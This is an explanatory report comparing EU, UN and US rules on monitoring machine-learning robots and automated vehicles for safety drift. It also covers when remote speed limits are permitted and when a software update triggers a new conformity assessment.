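A manufacturer selling a new robot arm in the EU must follow the 2006 Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that manufacturers get no period in which they may choose between the two. Dealers may keep selling products that were lawfully on the market before that date. The regulation does not cover motor vehicles.

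The regulation requires manufacturers to test samples of products on the market and investigate the results "when deemed appropriate" given the risk, but not to monitor their robots continuously for drift. Once they have reason to believe a robot does not comply, they must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and tell the authorities if it presents a risk. A remote speed cap could form part of a correction, although the European Union does not specifically mention such caps. Any remote connection must be safe, and losing it must not start the robot or change its settings dangerously.

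Whether an update requires a new assessment depends on the definition of a substantial modification. This is a physical or digital change after sale that meets all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk
- it makes new guards or protective devices necessary, in a way that requires changes to the safety control system, or it requires extra measures for stability or strength

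A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. This would probably apply to a factory that installs another firm's faster policy and therefore needs a new scanner wired into the safety controller. The same update would not count as a substantial modification if the original manufacturer had planned it. Retraining that made unsafe actions more frequent without requiring new protective measures apparently would not count either. The definition therefore misses some updates that reduce the margin, although the duty to correct a non-compliant robot remains.

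The regulation has stricter rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must help assess them, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the way the behaviour is intended to evolve. It must also be possible to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. The definitions do not explain "self-evolving", but the recitals exclude software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed automated functions. A person detector that learns in use is clearly covered if it triggers the stop. A neural network trained before sale and then frozen is harder to classify, because it no longer learns but nobody programmed its behaviour by hand. A policy that only chooses movements, with a separate scanner protecting people, would probably fall outside the category.

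Records will become easier to obtain. The robot must identify its safety-critical software and collect evidence of any modification. It must log new versions of its safety software for five years, and a self-evolving machine must also keep data on its software's safety decisions for one year. Both logs exist to prove compliance when an authority asks, so an owner who wants to detect drift should arrange for separate logs.

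The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a broader test for updates. Under *Recital 39*, a software update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the cybersecurity risk. *Recital 41* then calls for a compliance check and, where applicable, a new assessment. The check covers the cybersecurity rules, so an update that slows a robot's person detector might pass without anyone measuring the stopping distance again.

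### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act's Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. These rules come closest to a general duty to detect drift, but they do not apply directly to AI covered by machinery law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act's direct duties.

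The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Articles 72 and 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks in Europe, says that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on the Commission's wording. The list of articles does not include Article 43, which contains the AI Act's rule on reassessing modified systems. The machinery rule on substantial modification may therefore remain the main test for updates.

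The rules may differ for a robot that is also a medical device, because medical devices stayed on the list of products to which the AI Act applies directly. The main duties for high-risk AI in those products begin on 2 August 2028.

### Vehicles under UN and US rules

UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. If an update affects a characteristic covered by the vehicle's approval, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority. A new limit on the vehicle's capabilities goes through the same process if it is sent remotely as new software, but switching on a limit the authority has already approved may not have to. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or reach a safe state. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to look for safety drift.

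On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation on automated driving. It requires audited safety management over the system's whole life, and continuous monitoring and reporting of performance on the road (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also support their claims with a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months after formal notification to object to a new UN regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December. According to a May document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, the experts who drafted the regulation still had work to do on system updates, thresholds and the practical side of monitoring.

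The forum also considered a parallel technical regulation that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), includes monitoring after deployment. Such regulations bind manufacturers only once a country puts them into national law.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve updates in advance. A manufacturer that determines that a defect affects safety must report it within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. These duties begin with a known defect, so they do not require anyone to search for drift, although separate crash-reporting rules may reveal some. A manufacturer may impose temporary limits remotely, but it may not knowingly disable equipment that a federal safety standard requires.

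The Consumer Product Safety Act requires the manufacturer of a home robot to report a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Act's recall duties do not cover a factory arm, whose safety is mainly the employer's responsibility under workplace law.

| Law | Requires detecting drift? | Permits remote limits? | Requires reassessment after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Only sample testing where appropriate | Not specifically mentioned, but possible if safe | After a substantial modification |
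| AI Act duties for machinery, by 2 August 2028 | Probably, once the Commission has written the rules | Depends on those rules | Probably left to the Machinery Regulation |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | No | Yes, under the update procedure | If the update affects the approval |
| UN automated-driving regulation, adopted June 2026 | Yes | Probably, as part of safety management | Experts were still working on updates |
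| US vehicle recall law | No, but known defects must be reported | Yes, if required safety equipment still works | No advance approval by NHTSA |

None of these laws appears to set a numerical test for lifting a limit. A buyer can put one in the purchase contract, for example by requiring a stop test at full speed and a trial with no more than ten near misses in 4,240 hours. Agreeing on those numbers is easier before the sale than after one side has lost a month of work to a limit.
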